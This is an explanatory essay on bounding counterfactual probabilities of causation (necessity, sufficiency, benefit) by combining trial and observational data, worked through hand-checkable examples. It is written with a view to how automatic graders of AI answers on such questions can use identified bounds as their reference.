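# Grading AI Answers About Counterfactual Probabilities Against Partial Identification Bounds

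## What is a counterfactual probability, and why do data usually fail to fix it?

A counterfactual probability is the probability that something would have turned out differently if an earlier event had been different. Courts, doctors and epidemiologists often ask for such probabilities, mostly without using the name. For example, they ask whether a patient would have recovered without a drug, or whether a worker would have fallen ill without an exposure. Nobody can check the answer, because it concerns a course of events that never happened. Data combined with stated assumptions can often narrow the answer to a range, and the two ends of that range are its identified bounds. For many such questions, these bounds may be the only standard that people who test or train AI systems can grade answers against.

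*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; originally from 2000) illustrates the difficulty with an invented lawsuit. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease, and died. The manufacturer produces a randomised trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients on the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 without it. The plaintiff answers that the trial concerns patients in general, whereas Mr. A chose to take the drug and died. The question is how probable it is that the drug killed him.

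Suppose someone asks a language model about this case and it answers "about 12%". The answer is reasonable, since there are 16 deaths per 1,000 on the drug, 2 more than without it, and 2/16 is 12.5%. But this calculation assumes that the drug never prevents a death and that people who choose the drug are like the people in the trial. When Tian and Pearl add invented records of patients who decided for themselves whether to take the drug, the probability becomes 100%. They chose the figures to produce this result, and most data don't fix the probability so exactly. Still, an examiner with only the trial data could not have discovered that 12% was wrong.

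### Two outcomes, one of them out of sight

To give the question a definite meaning, statisticians assign each person two potential outcomes, the one they would have if treated and the one they would have if untreated. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, attributes this model to Donald Rubin and calls its central obstacle, that nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Holland's example of an apparent exception is a light switch. Turning it on and then off shows both outcomes only if nothing else affecting the light changed in between, which you would doubt if the light had been going on and off by itself. A patient who has died cannot be observed a second time under the other condition.

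Here x means that a person took the treatment, and x' means that they did not. Similarly, y means that the outcome occurred, and y' means that it did not. The counterfactual y_x means that the person would have the outcome if treated, and y_x' means that they would have it if untreated. The outcome can be anything that either happens or doesn't, such as death for Mr. A or recovery in the next example.

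With recovery as the outcome, two potential outcomes make four types of people:

- Those who always recover, treated or not.
- Those whom the treatment helps: they recover if treated and not otherwise.
- Those whom it harms: they recover only if untreated.
- Those who never recover.

Observing one person's treatment and outcome only narrows the four types to two. A patient who took the drug and recovered is either the type who recovers with or without it or the type the drug helps, and we can't tell which from the medical notes.

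The figures below are for an invented drug and are simple enough to check by hand. One group of patients entered a randomised trial. Another group from the same population chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and their doctors kept records.

| Source | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, treated arm | 60% of the arm | 40% of the arm |
| Trial, untreated arm | 40% of the arm | 60% of the arm |
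| Records, treated | 35% of all patients | 15% of all patients |
| Records, untreated | 15% of all patients | 35% of all patients |

In the records, 70% of the treated patients recovered (0.35 out of 0.50), compared with 30% of the untreated (0.15 out of 0.50). This 40-point gap is twice the gap in the trial, so the patients who chose treatment must have differed from those who did not in some way related to recovery. Statisticians call this confounding.

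### Three probabilities

Tian and Pearl define three probabilities of causation. Their definitions are still in use, and Watson and Beckers (2026) repeat them almost symbol for symbol in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*.

The **probability of necessity**, PN = P(y'_x' | x, y), is, among people who were treated and had the outcome, the share who would not have had it without treatment. This is the quantity at issue in Mr. A's lawsuit. Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, ties it to the usual standard in civil courts, which find for the plaintiff when the defendant's action more probably than not caused the damage. On that reading, the standard is met when PN is above one half.

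The **probability of sufficiency**, PS = P(y_x | x', y'), is the share of untreated people without the outcome who would have had it if treated. Tian and Pearl illustrate it with Mr. B, who stayed off the drug, survived, and wonders how risky it would be to start. Neither the death rate in the trial nor the death rate among people who chose the drug is his risk, because he is known to have avoided the drug and lived.

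The **probability of necessity and sufficiency**, PNS = P(y_x, y'_x'), is the share of the whole population who would have the outcome if treated but not if untreated. In the recovery example, it is the share of the helped type. Mueller and Pearl (2022) call it the probability of benefit in *Personalized Decision Making*.

One equation connects the three:

PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x', y') × PS

People of the helped type recover if they take the treatment and do not recover otherwise. The records therefore show each of them as either "treated and recovered" or "untreated and not recovered". PN is the proportion of the first group who are of the helped type, and PS is the corresponding proportion of the second.

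All of this relies on the consistency condition, which means that a treated person's actual outcome is the outcome they would have if treated, and likewise for the untreated. The condition lets us compare a trial with a set of records because it implies that a patient who chose the drug would have fared the same had a trial assigned it. Mueller and Pearl concede that clinicians rarely rely on this, since taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that can change how patients respond.

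### Different populations, identical data

The trial alone fixes two sums. The people who always recover and those the treatment helps together make up 60% of the population, which is the recovery rate in the treated arm. The people who always recover and those it harms together make up 40%, the recovery rate in the control arm. Many different mixes of these groups fit both sums, as three populations show.

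| Response type | No-harm population | All-affected population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Helped | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Harmed | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Never recovers | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Both populations would produce a trial with 60% recovery in the treated arm and 40% in the control arm. PNS is 0.2 in the no-harm population, where the drug harms nobody and makes no difference to most people. It is 0.6 in the all-affected population, where the drug determines whether each patient recovers, helping some and harming the others.

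Mueller and Pearl give a starker example, in which 10% of patients die in each arm. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of people and kill a different 10%. An official who cares only about the total number of deaths can treat the two possibilities as equivalent. But if the drug also relieves pain for a while, the difference matters to patients. Everyone would want the drug if it had no effect on deaths. If it saved some people and killed others, people in mild pain would avoid it, while some desperate people would take the risk.

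The records narrow the possibilities somewhat, because they rule out the all-affected population even though it fits the trial. In that population, every treated patient who recovered must be of the helped type, and so must every untreated patient who did not recover. These two groups make up 35% + 35% = 70% of the patients in the records, but the all-affected population fits the trial only if 60% of patients are of the helped type.

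The no-harm population and the mixed population are both consistent with the records. The no-harm population matches all four recorded figures if the helped patients split evenly between taking the treatment and not (10% of all patients each), the patients who always recover split into 25% who took it and 15% who did not, and those who never recover split into 15% who took it and 25% who did not. The mixed population matches the same figures if half of the helped and half of the harmed took the treatment, along with 15 of the 20 percentage points of patients who always recover and 5 of the 20 points who never recover.

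PN is twice as high in the mixed population as in the no-harm population. In both, treated patients who recovered make up 35% of everyone. The helped type accounts for 10 of those 35 points in the no-harm population, so PN is 0.29, and for 20 of them in the mixed population, so PN is 0.57. If the outcome were an injury instead of a recovery, the "more probable than not" standard would favor the defendant in the no-harm population and the plaintiff in the mixed one, on the same evidence.

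Trial data sometimes fix PNS exactly. For example, if nobody recovers untreated, then nobody is of the always-recovers or harmed type, so everyone who recovers in the treated arm was helped by the treatment. An added assumption can also fix PNS. In the running example, PNS = 0.2 if the drug harms no one, although the trial cannot confirm that assumption.

### More patients would not help

A larger trial would reduce sampling error but would not solve the identification problem. With 1,000 patients in each arm, the 60% recovery rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With 100,000, the margin is about a third of a point. Estimation concerns how closely a finite sample can determine a quantity that the study measures. Identification concerns what would remain unsettled even if the sample were unlimited and the margin of error were zero. Even then, the trial's results would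 fit both the no-harm and the mixed population.

A quantity is point identified when unlimited data and the stated assumptions fix it to one value, and partially identified when they confine it to a set of values. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes the division of labour as an inference engine that takes in a question, some assumptions and some data. It first derives a formula that would answer the question from ideal data, and only then estimates the formula's value from the sample. When no such formula exists, the engine should declare the question non-identifiable and stop. Watson and Beckers set the problem up the same way: they grant complete knowledge of what happens when people choose for themselves and of what happens when someone assigns the treatment, and the three probabilities remain underdetermined.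 (Their models also allow a person's response to be partly random, which raises the separate matter of whether people have a definite outcome under the option they did not take.)

Dividing patients into finer groups does not generally help either. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, imagine deciding who should get a scarce vaccine. Among people over sixty, 57% survive with it and 37% without it; among younger people, the rates are 55% and 45%. The average gain is 20 points for the older group and 10 for the younger, but a larger share of the younger group could still benefit, because an unknown number of people in each group may be worse off with the vaccine. The same problem remains however narrow the group, because each person is either vaccinated or not, and we never observe both outcomes for the same person.

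### Seeing, doing, imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about which things occur together, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Intervention questions are about the result of acting, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Counterfactual questions look back at a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. The records in the running example belong to the association level and the trial to the intervention level. PN, PS and PNS are all counterfactual.

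*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) works through one invented disease at all three levels of the hierarchy, and the answers differ widely. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients show, so most of those who take it are resistant. At the level of association, the drug looks excellent, because 74% of those who take it survive, against 32% of those who don't. At the level of intervention, it is harmful overall, since 25% of patients would survive if everybody took it and 40% would survive if nobody did. At the counterfactual level, the drug would have saved about 2% of the patients who went without it and died.

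Bareinboim and colleagues can compute that 2% only because they invented the disease and know how every type of patient responds. They also prove that, roughly, data from one level almost never fully determine the answers to questions at higher levels (the Causal Hierarchy Theorem). They add that no conceivable experiment could sample how the untreated patients who died would have responded to the drug, because nobody can revive them and treat them.

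### What a grader needs

An automatic grader is a program that marks an AI system's answer without human involvement. The simplest kind checks whether the answer matches a reference answer. Testers use graders to measure what a model can do, and developers also use them to train models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, the grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned more reward more likely. The method has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether a final answer is right or whether code passes its tests.

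*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies RLVR to causal questions, including counterfactual ones. The answer determines 80% of the reward and its format the other 20%. The program rounds the model's stated probabilities and the reference to two decimal places, then gives the full answer reward if the distance between them is below 0.01 and none otherwise. For a yes-or-no variable, that distance is the difference between the stated and reference probabilities of "yes".

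Such a strict check makes sense there because the question includes a complete description of an artificial world: ten yes-or-no variables, which ones influence which, and the probabilities that govern each. A solver computes the exact answer from the same description. Lu and colleagues note that the levels usually differ in the knowledge they require, and that supplying the full causal model removes this difference. The task is then a hard calculation with one right answer.

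A question about a real drug comes with a trial and some records but doesn't describe how each type of patient responds, so the solver can't determine a single number. In the running example, a grader whose reference answer is PN = 0.29 would give no credit for 0.57, even though 0.57 is the true value in the mixed population, which matches every figure in the table.

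## How do a trial and observational records together bound it?

Many populations besides the no-harm and mixed ones match every figure from the trial and the records. The bounds on PN are its lowest and highest values across all the matching populations, so finding the bounds is a search problem. Tian and Pearl put this problem in a form that a computer can solve exactly.

### Eight unknown shares

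A patient who is free to choose can either take the treatment or go without it, whichever of the four response types they belong to. This makes eight groups, and the only unknowns are their shares of the population.

| Response type | Chooses the treatment | Goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | a₁ | a₀ |
| Helped | b₁ | b₀ |
| Harmed | c₁ | c₀ |
| Never recovers | d₁ | d₀ |

Tian and Pearl reach the same eight numbers by starting with four yes-or-no facts about a patient: whether they took the treatment, whether they recovered, whether they would recover if treated, and whether they would recover if untreated. These facts have sixteen combinations, and the consistency condition rules out half of them, leaving eight. For example, a treated patient who would recover if treated must have recovered.

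The records supply four equations. Patients who took the treatment and recovered, for instance, must be of the always-recovers type or the helped type.

- a₁ + b₁ = P(x, y) = 0.35
- c₁ + d₁ = P(x, y') = 0.15
- a₀ + c₀ = P(x', y) = 0.15
- b₀ + d₀ = P(x', y') = 0.35

The trial supplies two more. Because it assigns treatment at random, each arm contains all eight groups in the same proportions as the population, including people who would have chosen the other option.

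- a₁ + a₀ + b₁ + b₀ = P(y_x) = 0.60
- a₁ + a₀ + c₁ + c₀ = P(y_x') = 0.40

Both lists use the same letters for the same numbers, which is correct only if the two studies sampled the same population. Tian and Pearl call this assumption the basic axiom of controlled experimentation, because without it nobody could apply a trial's result to patients outside the trial.

The three probabilities of causation are then:

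- PNS = b₁ + b₀
- PN = b₁ / P(x, y)
- PS = b₀ / P(x', y')

Eight unknowns and six equations leave two unknowns free to vary, as long as no share is negative.

### The linear programme

Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a sum such as b₁ + b₀ subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard solvers do it quickly. Maximising b₁ + b₀ subject to the six equations gives the upper bound on PNS, and minimising it gives the lower bound.

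The resulting bounds are sharp, meaning that for each end, some population that fits all the data has exactly that value. Neither end can therefore be tightened without new data or new assumptions. Every value in between is also possible, because any mixture of two populations that fit the data also fits.

A solver computes the two bounds for one dataset at a time. Tian and Pearl wanted formulas that would hold for any data, so they used a program Alexander Balke wrote for his 1995 doctoral thesis. Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, with the same optimum. In the dual, the data affect the quantity to optimise but not the constraints, so the region of allowed solutions is the same for every dataset. The optimum is always at a corner of that region, and each corner corresponds to one expression in the data. Balke's program lists the corners, so each bound is the largest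 or smallest of a short list of expressions.

### The same answer by hand

With two treatments and two outcomes, you can also solve the problem by hand. In the trial's untreated arm, 40% recover. In the records, 15% of all patients choose to go untreated and recover. The other 25 percentage points in the trial must come from people who would have chosen the treatment.

The half of the population who choose the treatment make up 50 percentage points. With the treatment, 35 of those points recover. Without it, 25 would have recovered and 25 would not. The helped patients are the overlap between the 35 points who recover with the treatment and the 25 who would not have recovered without it. That overlap is at most 25 points, the size of the smaller group. It is at least 10 points, because the two groups add up to 60 points but the half contains only 50. Dividing by the 35 points who recover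 gives a PN between 0.286 and 0.714.

The same calculation applies to the half of the population that goes without treatment, where 35 points do not recover. In the treated arm, 60% recover. People who chose the treatment make up 35 of those points, so the other 25 are people who went without but would have recovered if treated. The overlap between these 25 points and the 35 points who do not recover without treatment is again between 10 and 25 points, so PS is also between 0.286 and 0.714.

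PNS is the sum of the two overlaps. The size of one does not constrain the size of the other, so both can be at their minimum or both at their maximum, and PNS lies between 0.2 and 0.5. It is 0.2 in the no-harm population and reaches 0.5 if the treatment helps 50% of people and harms 30%, while 10% recover with or without it and 10% never recover.

The overlap rule (mathematicians call it the Fréchet inequalities) works for any data. In symbols it gives Tian and Pearl's formulas:

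| | Lower bound: the largest of | Upper bound: the smallest of |
|---|---|---|
| PN | 0; (P(y) − P(y_x')) / P(x, y) | 1; (P(y'_x') − P(x', y')) / P(x, y) |
| PS | 0; (P(y_x) − P(y)) / P(x', y') | 1; (P(y_x) − P(x, y)) / P(x', y') |

PNS has four limits on each side, because each overlap has two possible limits and two times two is four.

| PNS is | Running example |
|---|---|
| at least 0 | 0 |
| at least P(y_x) − P(y_x') | 0.2 |
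| at least P(y) − P(y_x') | 0.1 |
| at least P(y_x) − P(y) | 0.1 |
| at most P(y_x) | 0.6 |
| at most P(y'_x') | 0.6 |
| at most P(x, y) + P(x', y') | 0.7 |
| at most P(y_x) − P(y_x') + P(x, y') + P(x', y) | 0.5 |

The lower bound is 0.2, the largest of the "at least" values, and the upper bound is 0.5, the smallest of the "at most" values.

Anyone who copies the PNS formula into a grader should check that P(y'_x'), the share who would not recover if untreated, has both primes, because some copies lose one. In copies of the paper by Mueller and colleagues, one theorem has P(y_x') instead, although the paper gives the correct expression earlier. In copies of Li and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, one theorem has P(y'_x). In the running example, either slip lowers the upper bound from 0.5 to 0.4, so a grader would wrongly mark 0.45 as impossible. The correct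 expression is easy to remember because patients whom the treatment helps would not recover without it, so they cannot outnumber the people who would not recover if untreated.

### What each source contributes

When one source is missing, the expressions that depend on it drop out of the formulas.

| Data | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records alone | 0 to 0.70 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Trial alone | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
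| Both | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.286 to 0.714 | 0.286 to 0.714 |

The records alone cap PNS at 0.70, the limit that ruled out the all-affected population, but they cannot show that the treatment helps anyone. The trial alone gives a positive lower bound here, but not always. *Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data* (Mueller, 2021) describes a hypothetical trial in which 40% are cured in both arms, so PNS could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

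Neither the trial nor the observational records alone restrict PN or PS. PN concerns people who chose to take the treatment and recovered. The trial doesn't identify these people, and the records identify them but don't show how they would have fared untreated.

The combined interval for PNS is also narrower than the overlap of the two separate intervals, which runs from 0.2 to 0.6. So a grader has to use the full formula or the linear programme instead of intersecting the separate intervals.

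The two sources must also be compatible. P(y_x) must be at least P(x, y), since everyone who chose the treatment and recovered would also recover in the treated arm, and at most 1 − P(x, y'). The same limits apply to P(y_x') with treated and untreated swapped. In the running example, P(y_x) = 0.60 lies between 0.35 and 0.85, and P(y_x') = 0.40 lies between 0.15 and 0.65. If the sources break these limits, no population fits both, and the linear programme has no solution. Either the two studies sampled different populations or taking part in the trial changed how people responded.

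### Why people's own choices add information

Mueller and Pearl point out that confounding helps narrow these bounds, which don't involve comparing people who chose a treatment with people who didn't. Trialists usually distrust observational records because confounding can distort that comparison.

The records separate would-be takers from would-be decliners, whom randomisation mixes together in both arms of the trial. The trial gives only the average for each arm, but the records show how takers do with the treatment and how decliners do without it. Subtracting these groups' contributions from the trial's averages lets us calculate how takers would do without the treatment and how decliners would do with it. In the running example, 70% of takers recover, and 50% of takers would have recovered without the treatment. Among decliners, 30% recover, and 50% would have recovered with the treatment.

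The treatment therefore raises recovery by 20 points in both groups, and takers are better off to begin with. From the trial alone, it was possible that nobody would recover both with and without treatment, since the recovery rates of 60% and 40% add up to 100%. Among takers, the rates are 70% and 50%, which add up to 120%, so at least 20% of takers must recover either way. They make up at least 10% of the whole population, which lowers the upper bound on PNS from 0.6 to 0.5.

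In one of Mueller and Pearl's two extreme cases, 10% of patients die in each arm of the trial, but a survey finds that everyone survives when free to choose, whether or not they take the drug. The drug must affect some patients, because otherwise 10% would have died whatever they chose. Here the formulas give a single answer, which is that the drug saves 10% of people and kills another 10%. When free to choose, all of these patients somehow make the choice that keeps them alive.

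In the other case, everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who declined it survived. Mueller and Pearl observe that the drug then saves nobody, because a person it saves must survive with it and die without it. Such a person would have survived after choosing the drug or died after declining it, and the records show neither outcome. The trial's figures also imply that the takers are exactly 10% of the population and that all of them would have died without the drug. The drug therefore has no effect on anybody's survival, even though only the people who chose it died.

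### The drug lawsuit

The same subtraction settles the case of Mr. A. In the trial, 1.6% of people died on the drug and 1.4% died without it. The plaintiff adds records of 1,000 people who chose the drug, of whom 2 died, and 1,000 who did not, of whom 28 died.

In the records, people who chose the drug died far less often, which at first seems to favour the manufacturer. But the manufacturer asks the court to ignore the records, arguing that they may be biased because incurable patients might be especially drawn to a drug that relieves their symptoms.

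With death as the outcome y, P(y) = 0.015, P(x, y) = 0.001 and P(x', y') = 0.486. In the trial's untreated arm, 1.4% died, so the lower bound on PN is (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1. Since no probability can exceed 1, PN is exactly 1. People who declined the drug and died also make up 1.4% of everyone (28 out of 2,000). They account for the whole death rate in the untreated arm, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug killed every drug-taker who died, including Mr. A. The terminal patients had avoided the drug, contrary to what the manufacturer suggested.

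The estimate from the trial alone was 0.125. Epidemiologists call this the excess risk ratio and often use it as the probability of causation. It is not a valid estimate of that probability here because the people who chose the drug differed from those in the trial. They died at a rate of 0.2%, compared with 1.6% in the trial's treated arm.

PNS lies between 0.002 and 0.016. PS lies between 0.002 and 0.031, which is the range of Mr. B's risk if he starts the drug. He bases his own estimate on the 0.2% of drug-takers who died, while the estimate from the trial is 1.6%. His actual risk could be as low as his own estimate or as high as 3.1%, about fifteen times his estimate and nearly twice the trial's.

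The result depends on the exact figures Tian and Pearl chose. If 15 people in the untreated arm had died instead of 14, the lower bound on PN would drop from 1 to 0, and PN could take any value from 0 to 1. The interval shrinks to a point here only because a trial figure lies exactly on one of the compatibility limits set by the records. Real samples rarely fall exactly on a limit, and rarely do so again when the study is repeated.

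### Men and women with the same trial results

Mueller and Pearl's main example, a new drug for a deadly disease, also depends on figures at the limits. In a trial, 489 of 1,000 treated women and 490 of 1,000 treated men survived. Without treatment, 210 of 1,000 survived in each sex. A doctor with only these results would treat both sexes alike.

A survey then follows 2,000 women and 2,000 men who are free to buy the drug. In each sex, 70% take it.

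| | Took it, survived | Took it, died | Went without, survived | Went without, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 378 | 1,022 | 420 | 180 |
| Men | 980 | 420 | 420 | 180 |

The formulas now give single values. The drug saves 27.9% of women and harms none. It saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

In the trial's untreated arm, 21% of men survived. In the observational records, men who declined the drug and survived also made up 21% of all men (420 of 2,000). So no man who chose the drug would have survived without it, and the 49% of men who took it and lived would have died without it. In the trial's treated arm, 49% of men survived, which equals the share in the records who chose the drug and lived. So no man who declined the drug would have survived on it, and the 21% who declined it and lived would have died on it.

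The women who chose the drug would also all have died without it, and those who took it and lived made up 18.9% of all women. In the trial's treated arm, 48.9% survived. The other 30 points must come from the women who declined the drug. They made up 30% of all women, so all of them would have survived with it. This group consists of the 9% of all women who died without the drug and the 21% who would survive either way. The drug would therefore save 18.9% + 9% = 27.9% of all women.

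The trial result for women is 489 and not 490 for a reason. Mueller and Pearl say in a footnote that they did not need the difference but included it to get clean single values. In fact their survey figures do require it. With 490 survivors, the lower bound on the women's PNS would be 0.280 and the upper bound 0.279, which is impossible. (The example also exposes the lost prime. With P(y_x') in place of P(y'_x'), the upper bound for men would be 0.21, far below the lower bound of 0.49.)

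Mueller and Pearl conclude that women can take the drug without hesitation and that men face a serious decision. They add that 70% of men would survive if doctors could find a marker for the men the drug would kill and withhold it from them. Men in the survey, who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, already survived at that rate (1,400 of 2,000), so their own choices serve as the marker.

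Critics have accepted Mueller and Pearl's arithmetic but disputed the conclusion they draw from it. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that they compare two methods unfairly, because they use the survey in the counterfactual analysis but not in the ordinary one. An ordinary analysis compares average outcomes under treatment and no treatment, without asking about any individual's two potential outcomes. If it also uses the survey, it finds the danger to men, because 70% of the men who decline the drug survive without it and none would survive with it. The rejoinder claims to prove that the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm.

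The formulas suggest why. The lower bound on the share of people harmed rises above zero only when treatment lowers the average survival of takers or of decliners, and an ordinary analysis can compute both averages. So the objection seems right about detecting harm, but bounds are still needed when someone asks for PN itself, as a court does. How a patient or doctor should act on an interval is a separate question.

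### When records are worth collecting

A company that has run a trial may want to know in advance whether records would narrow the bounds enough to be worth the cost. Li and Pearl work out the average gain for PNS. They assume that every value of the relevant record figure that is compatible with the trial is equally likely. Let m be the smallest of P(y_x), P(y'_x), P(y_x') and P(y'_x'). The expected rise in the lower bound is

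m² / min{P(y_x) + P(y_x'), P(y'_x) + P(y'_x')}

and the expected fall in the upper bound is

m² / min{P(y_x) + P(y'_x'), P(y'_x) + P(y_x')}.

Both are largest, at 0.25, when half the patients in each arm recover. They shrink towards zero as either arm's recovery rate approaches 0 or 1.

In Li and Pearl's first example, 53% of vaccinated people in a trial avoid infection, as do 48% of the unvaccinated. The trial alone leaves PNS between 0.05 and 0.52. By their formulas, adding observational records is expected to raise the lower bound by about 0.22 and cut the upper bound by about 0.23. Hypothetical records for 1,500 people narrow the interval to between 0.33 and 0.41. In a second example, 10% of customers buy a hybrid car when offered a discount and 90% buy one without it. The trial alone leaves PNS between 0 and 0.1, and records are expected to raise the lower bound by only 0.01, so Li and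 Pearl advise the dealer against collecting them.

For the running example, the formulas predict that the lower bound will rise by 0.16 and the upper bound will fall by 0.20. The actual records leave the lower bound unchanged and reduce the upper bound by 0.10. Records raise the lower bound only when their overall recovery rate is higher than the rates in both trial arms or lower than both. In the vaccine example, only 20% of people free to choose avoid infection, far below the rate in either arm. In the running example, the overall rate is 50%, which is between the arms' rates of 40% and 60%.

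Assuming that all compatible records are equally likely probably overstates how much real records narrow the bounds on PNS, because it gives extreme confounding the same weight as mild confounding. With no confounding, the overall rate in the records is an average of the two arms' rates, and the records do not narrow the bounds.

Records can still narrow the bounds a great deal. In the vaccine-rationing example from Mueller and colleagues, the trial alone left PNS between 20% and 57% for people over sixty and between 10% and 55% for younger people. Adding suitable records narrows these intervals to 20% to 40% and 40% to 55%, respectively. The younger group then has at least as good a claim to the scarce vaccine, although its average gain in the trial was half as large.

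Tian and Pearl's bounds are sharp for the data they use, but more detailed data can narrow them. Mueller and colleagues imagine a trial in which half the population has one ancestry and half another. Vaccination raises survival from 20% to 75% in the first group and lowers it from 60% to 25% in the second. Without the ancestry data, PNS for the whole population is between 0.1 and 0.5. Bounding each group separately and averaging the results gives 0.275 to 0.5.

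The answer also changes when a person's ancestry is known. In the first group, PNS lies between 0.55 and 0.75, entirely outside the interval for the whole population. Both intervals are correct, but for different groups. Anyone writing a question for an AI system therefore has to specify the group, or a grader may mark a right answer wrong.

### More than two treatments or outcomes

Many real questions involve more than two treatments or outcomes. A patient may be choosing between surgery, chemotherapy and radiation, and the result may be cure, no change or death. The linear programme still applies in principle, but with m treatments and n outcomes it has m × nᵐ unknowns. That is 8 with two of each, 81 with three of each, and 100 billion with ten of each. Listing all the corners to obtain a formula becomes impractical long before ten of each.

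Li and Pearl (2024), in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, derive formulas for the bounds directly from the Fréchet inequalities. The bounds are sharp when the question involves one hypothetical outcome. In their example, Bob took a course at institute A to help him find a job but did not find one, and the question is whether he would have succeeded at institute B or C. In the trial, 78% of people succeeded at B and 50% at C. But among people who chose for themselves, 9% of B's students found jobs and 96% of C's did. The bounds on Bob's chance of success are 0.72 to 1 at B and 0 to 0.042 at C.

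If everyone went to C, 50.3% would succeed. People who chose C and succeeded make up 49.9% of the population, so only 0.4% of the population went elsewhere but would have succeeded at C.

When a question combines several hypothetical outcomes, Li and Pearl build the bounds recursively from bounds on simpler combinations. These bounds are valid but no longer sharp, because the populations that produce the extreme value at one step may differ from those that produce it at the next.

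Li and Pearl apply the method to an elderly cancer patient who asks how likely it is that he would die after surgery, see no change with chemotherapy and be cured by radiation. Each of these outcomes has a probability above 0.6 in the trial. The probability of all three together is at most 0.099, because anyone with this pattern must appear in the records as a surgery patient who died, a chemotherapy patient with no change or a radiation patient who was cured, and only 89 of the 900 patients do. Li and Pearl conclude that the patient should not consider radiation, but this doesn't follow. Radiation cured 63% of those who received it in the trial, and the bound, though correct, is for a particular combination of three responses, which isn't what he needed to know to decide.

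Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, replace the recursion with closed-form formulas that give the bounds in one step. In their example, doctors want to know what fraction of patients with high blood pressure would do well on one treatment, poorly on a second and moderately on a third. The recursive method gives bounds of 0.428 to 0.588. The closed-form bounds are 0.509 to 0.588, so most patients respond this way.

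The typical gain is much smaller. In 10,000 simulated cases with three treatments and three outcomes, the new bounds were narrower in 1,737, and the average width fell only from 0.169 to 0.166. Shu and colleagues prove that their bounds are valid for any number of treatments and outcomes. They checked sharpness only for three or four values, by comparing the bounds with Balke's linear programme, and they conjecture that the bounds are sharp in general.

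If the bounds are valid but too wide, a grader will never reject the true value, but it will accept some answers that the data rule out, such as 0.45 in the blood pressure example under the recursive method. With three treatments and three outcomes, a grader can avoid this by solving the linear programme directly, because it has few enough unknowns (81) for an ordinary solver.

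## What do Manski's bounds add, and what does each assumption buy?

Tian and Pearl's interval for PN needs a trial as well as records, and often nobody has run a trial. With the records alone, PN in the running example could be anything from 0 to 1. The economist Charles Manski has worked since the late 1980s on what people can learn from records alone. He first works out the interval without assuming anything about who chose the treatment or how they responded to it. Then he adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each one narrows the interval.

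Manski mostly bounds the average effect, which is the recovery rate if everyone took the treatment minus the rate if nobody did. In the running example, the trial's estimate is 0.2 (60% minus 40%). We can therefore compute bounds from the records alone and check them against the trial.

### The records with no assumptions

Half the patients in the records took the drug, and those who took it and recovered make up 35% of all patients. The records don't show how the other half would have done on it. If none of them would have recovered, the recovery rate with everyone on the drug would be 35%. If all of them would have, it would be 85%. Patients who didn't take the drug and recovered make up 15% of all patients, so in the same way, the recovery rate with nobody on the drug is between 15% and 65%. The average effect is therefore at least 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 and at most 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70.

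For any yes-or-no outcome, the limits are

−[P(x, y') + P(x', y)] ≤ average effect ≤ P(x, y) + P(x', y').

The width of this interval is the sum of all four recorded shares, so it is always 1, as *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) notes. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) treats the unseen outcomes as missing data. The interval for each recovery rate is as wide as the share of people whose outcome under that option is missing. Each person is missing one of their two potential outcomes, so the two widths add to 1. Without any data, the effect could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the records always rule out half of that range.

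Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, credit James Robins and Manski with deriving these bounds independently, in 1989 and 1990. They add that the interval always contains zero, because a treatment that does nothing for anyone fits every set of records. In the running example, if the drug did nothing, the patients who recovered would all have recovered anyway, and more of them happened to choose the drug. So records alone can never show whether a treatment helps or harms on average, however many patients they cover and however large the gap between the two groups.

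The bounds also depend on the outcome having a lowest and a highest value, as recovery does. For an outcome without limits, the missing values could be arbitrarily large, so the interval is infinite. Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, claim to bound such outcomes from observational data, which seems to conflict with this argument.

### Treatments that never harm, and patients who choose them

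In 1997 Manski studied monotone treatment response, the assumption that the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. With a yes-or-no outcome, this is monotonicity. Richardson and colleagues suggest the annual flu vaccine as a plausible case, since there is no evidence that it makes people more likely to catch flu.

Under this assumption, patients who recovered without the drug would also have recovered with it, so at least 35% + 15% = 50% would recover if everyone took it. Likewise, treated patients who did not recover would not have recovered untreated, so at most 50% would recover if nobody took it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that the no-assumption bounds on an outcome use only the people who received that treatment, while the new bounds use everyone. The average effect is now between 0 and 0.70. The upper limit is unchanged because the case most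 favourable to the drug already involved no harm. The lower limit of zero comes from the assumption rather than the records.

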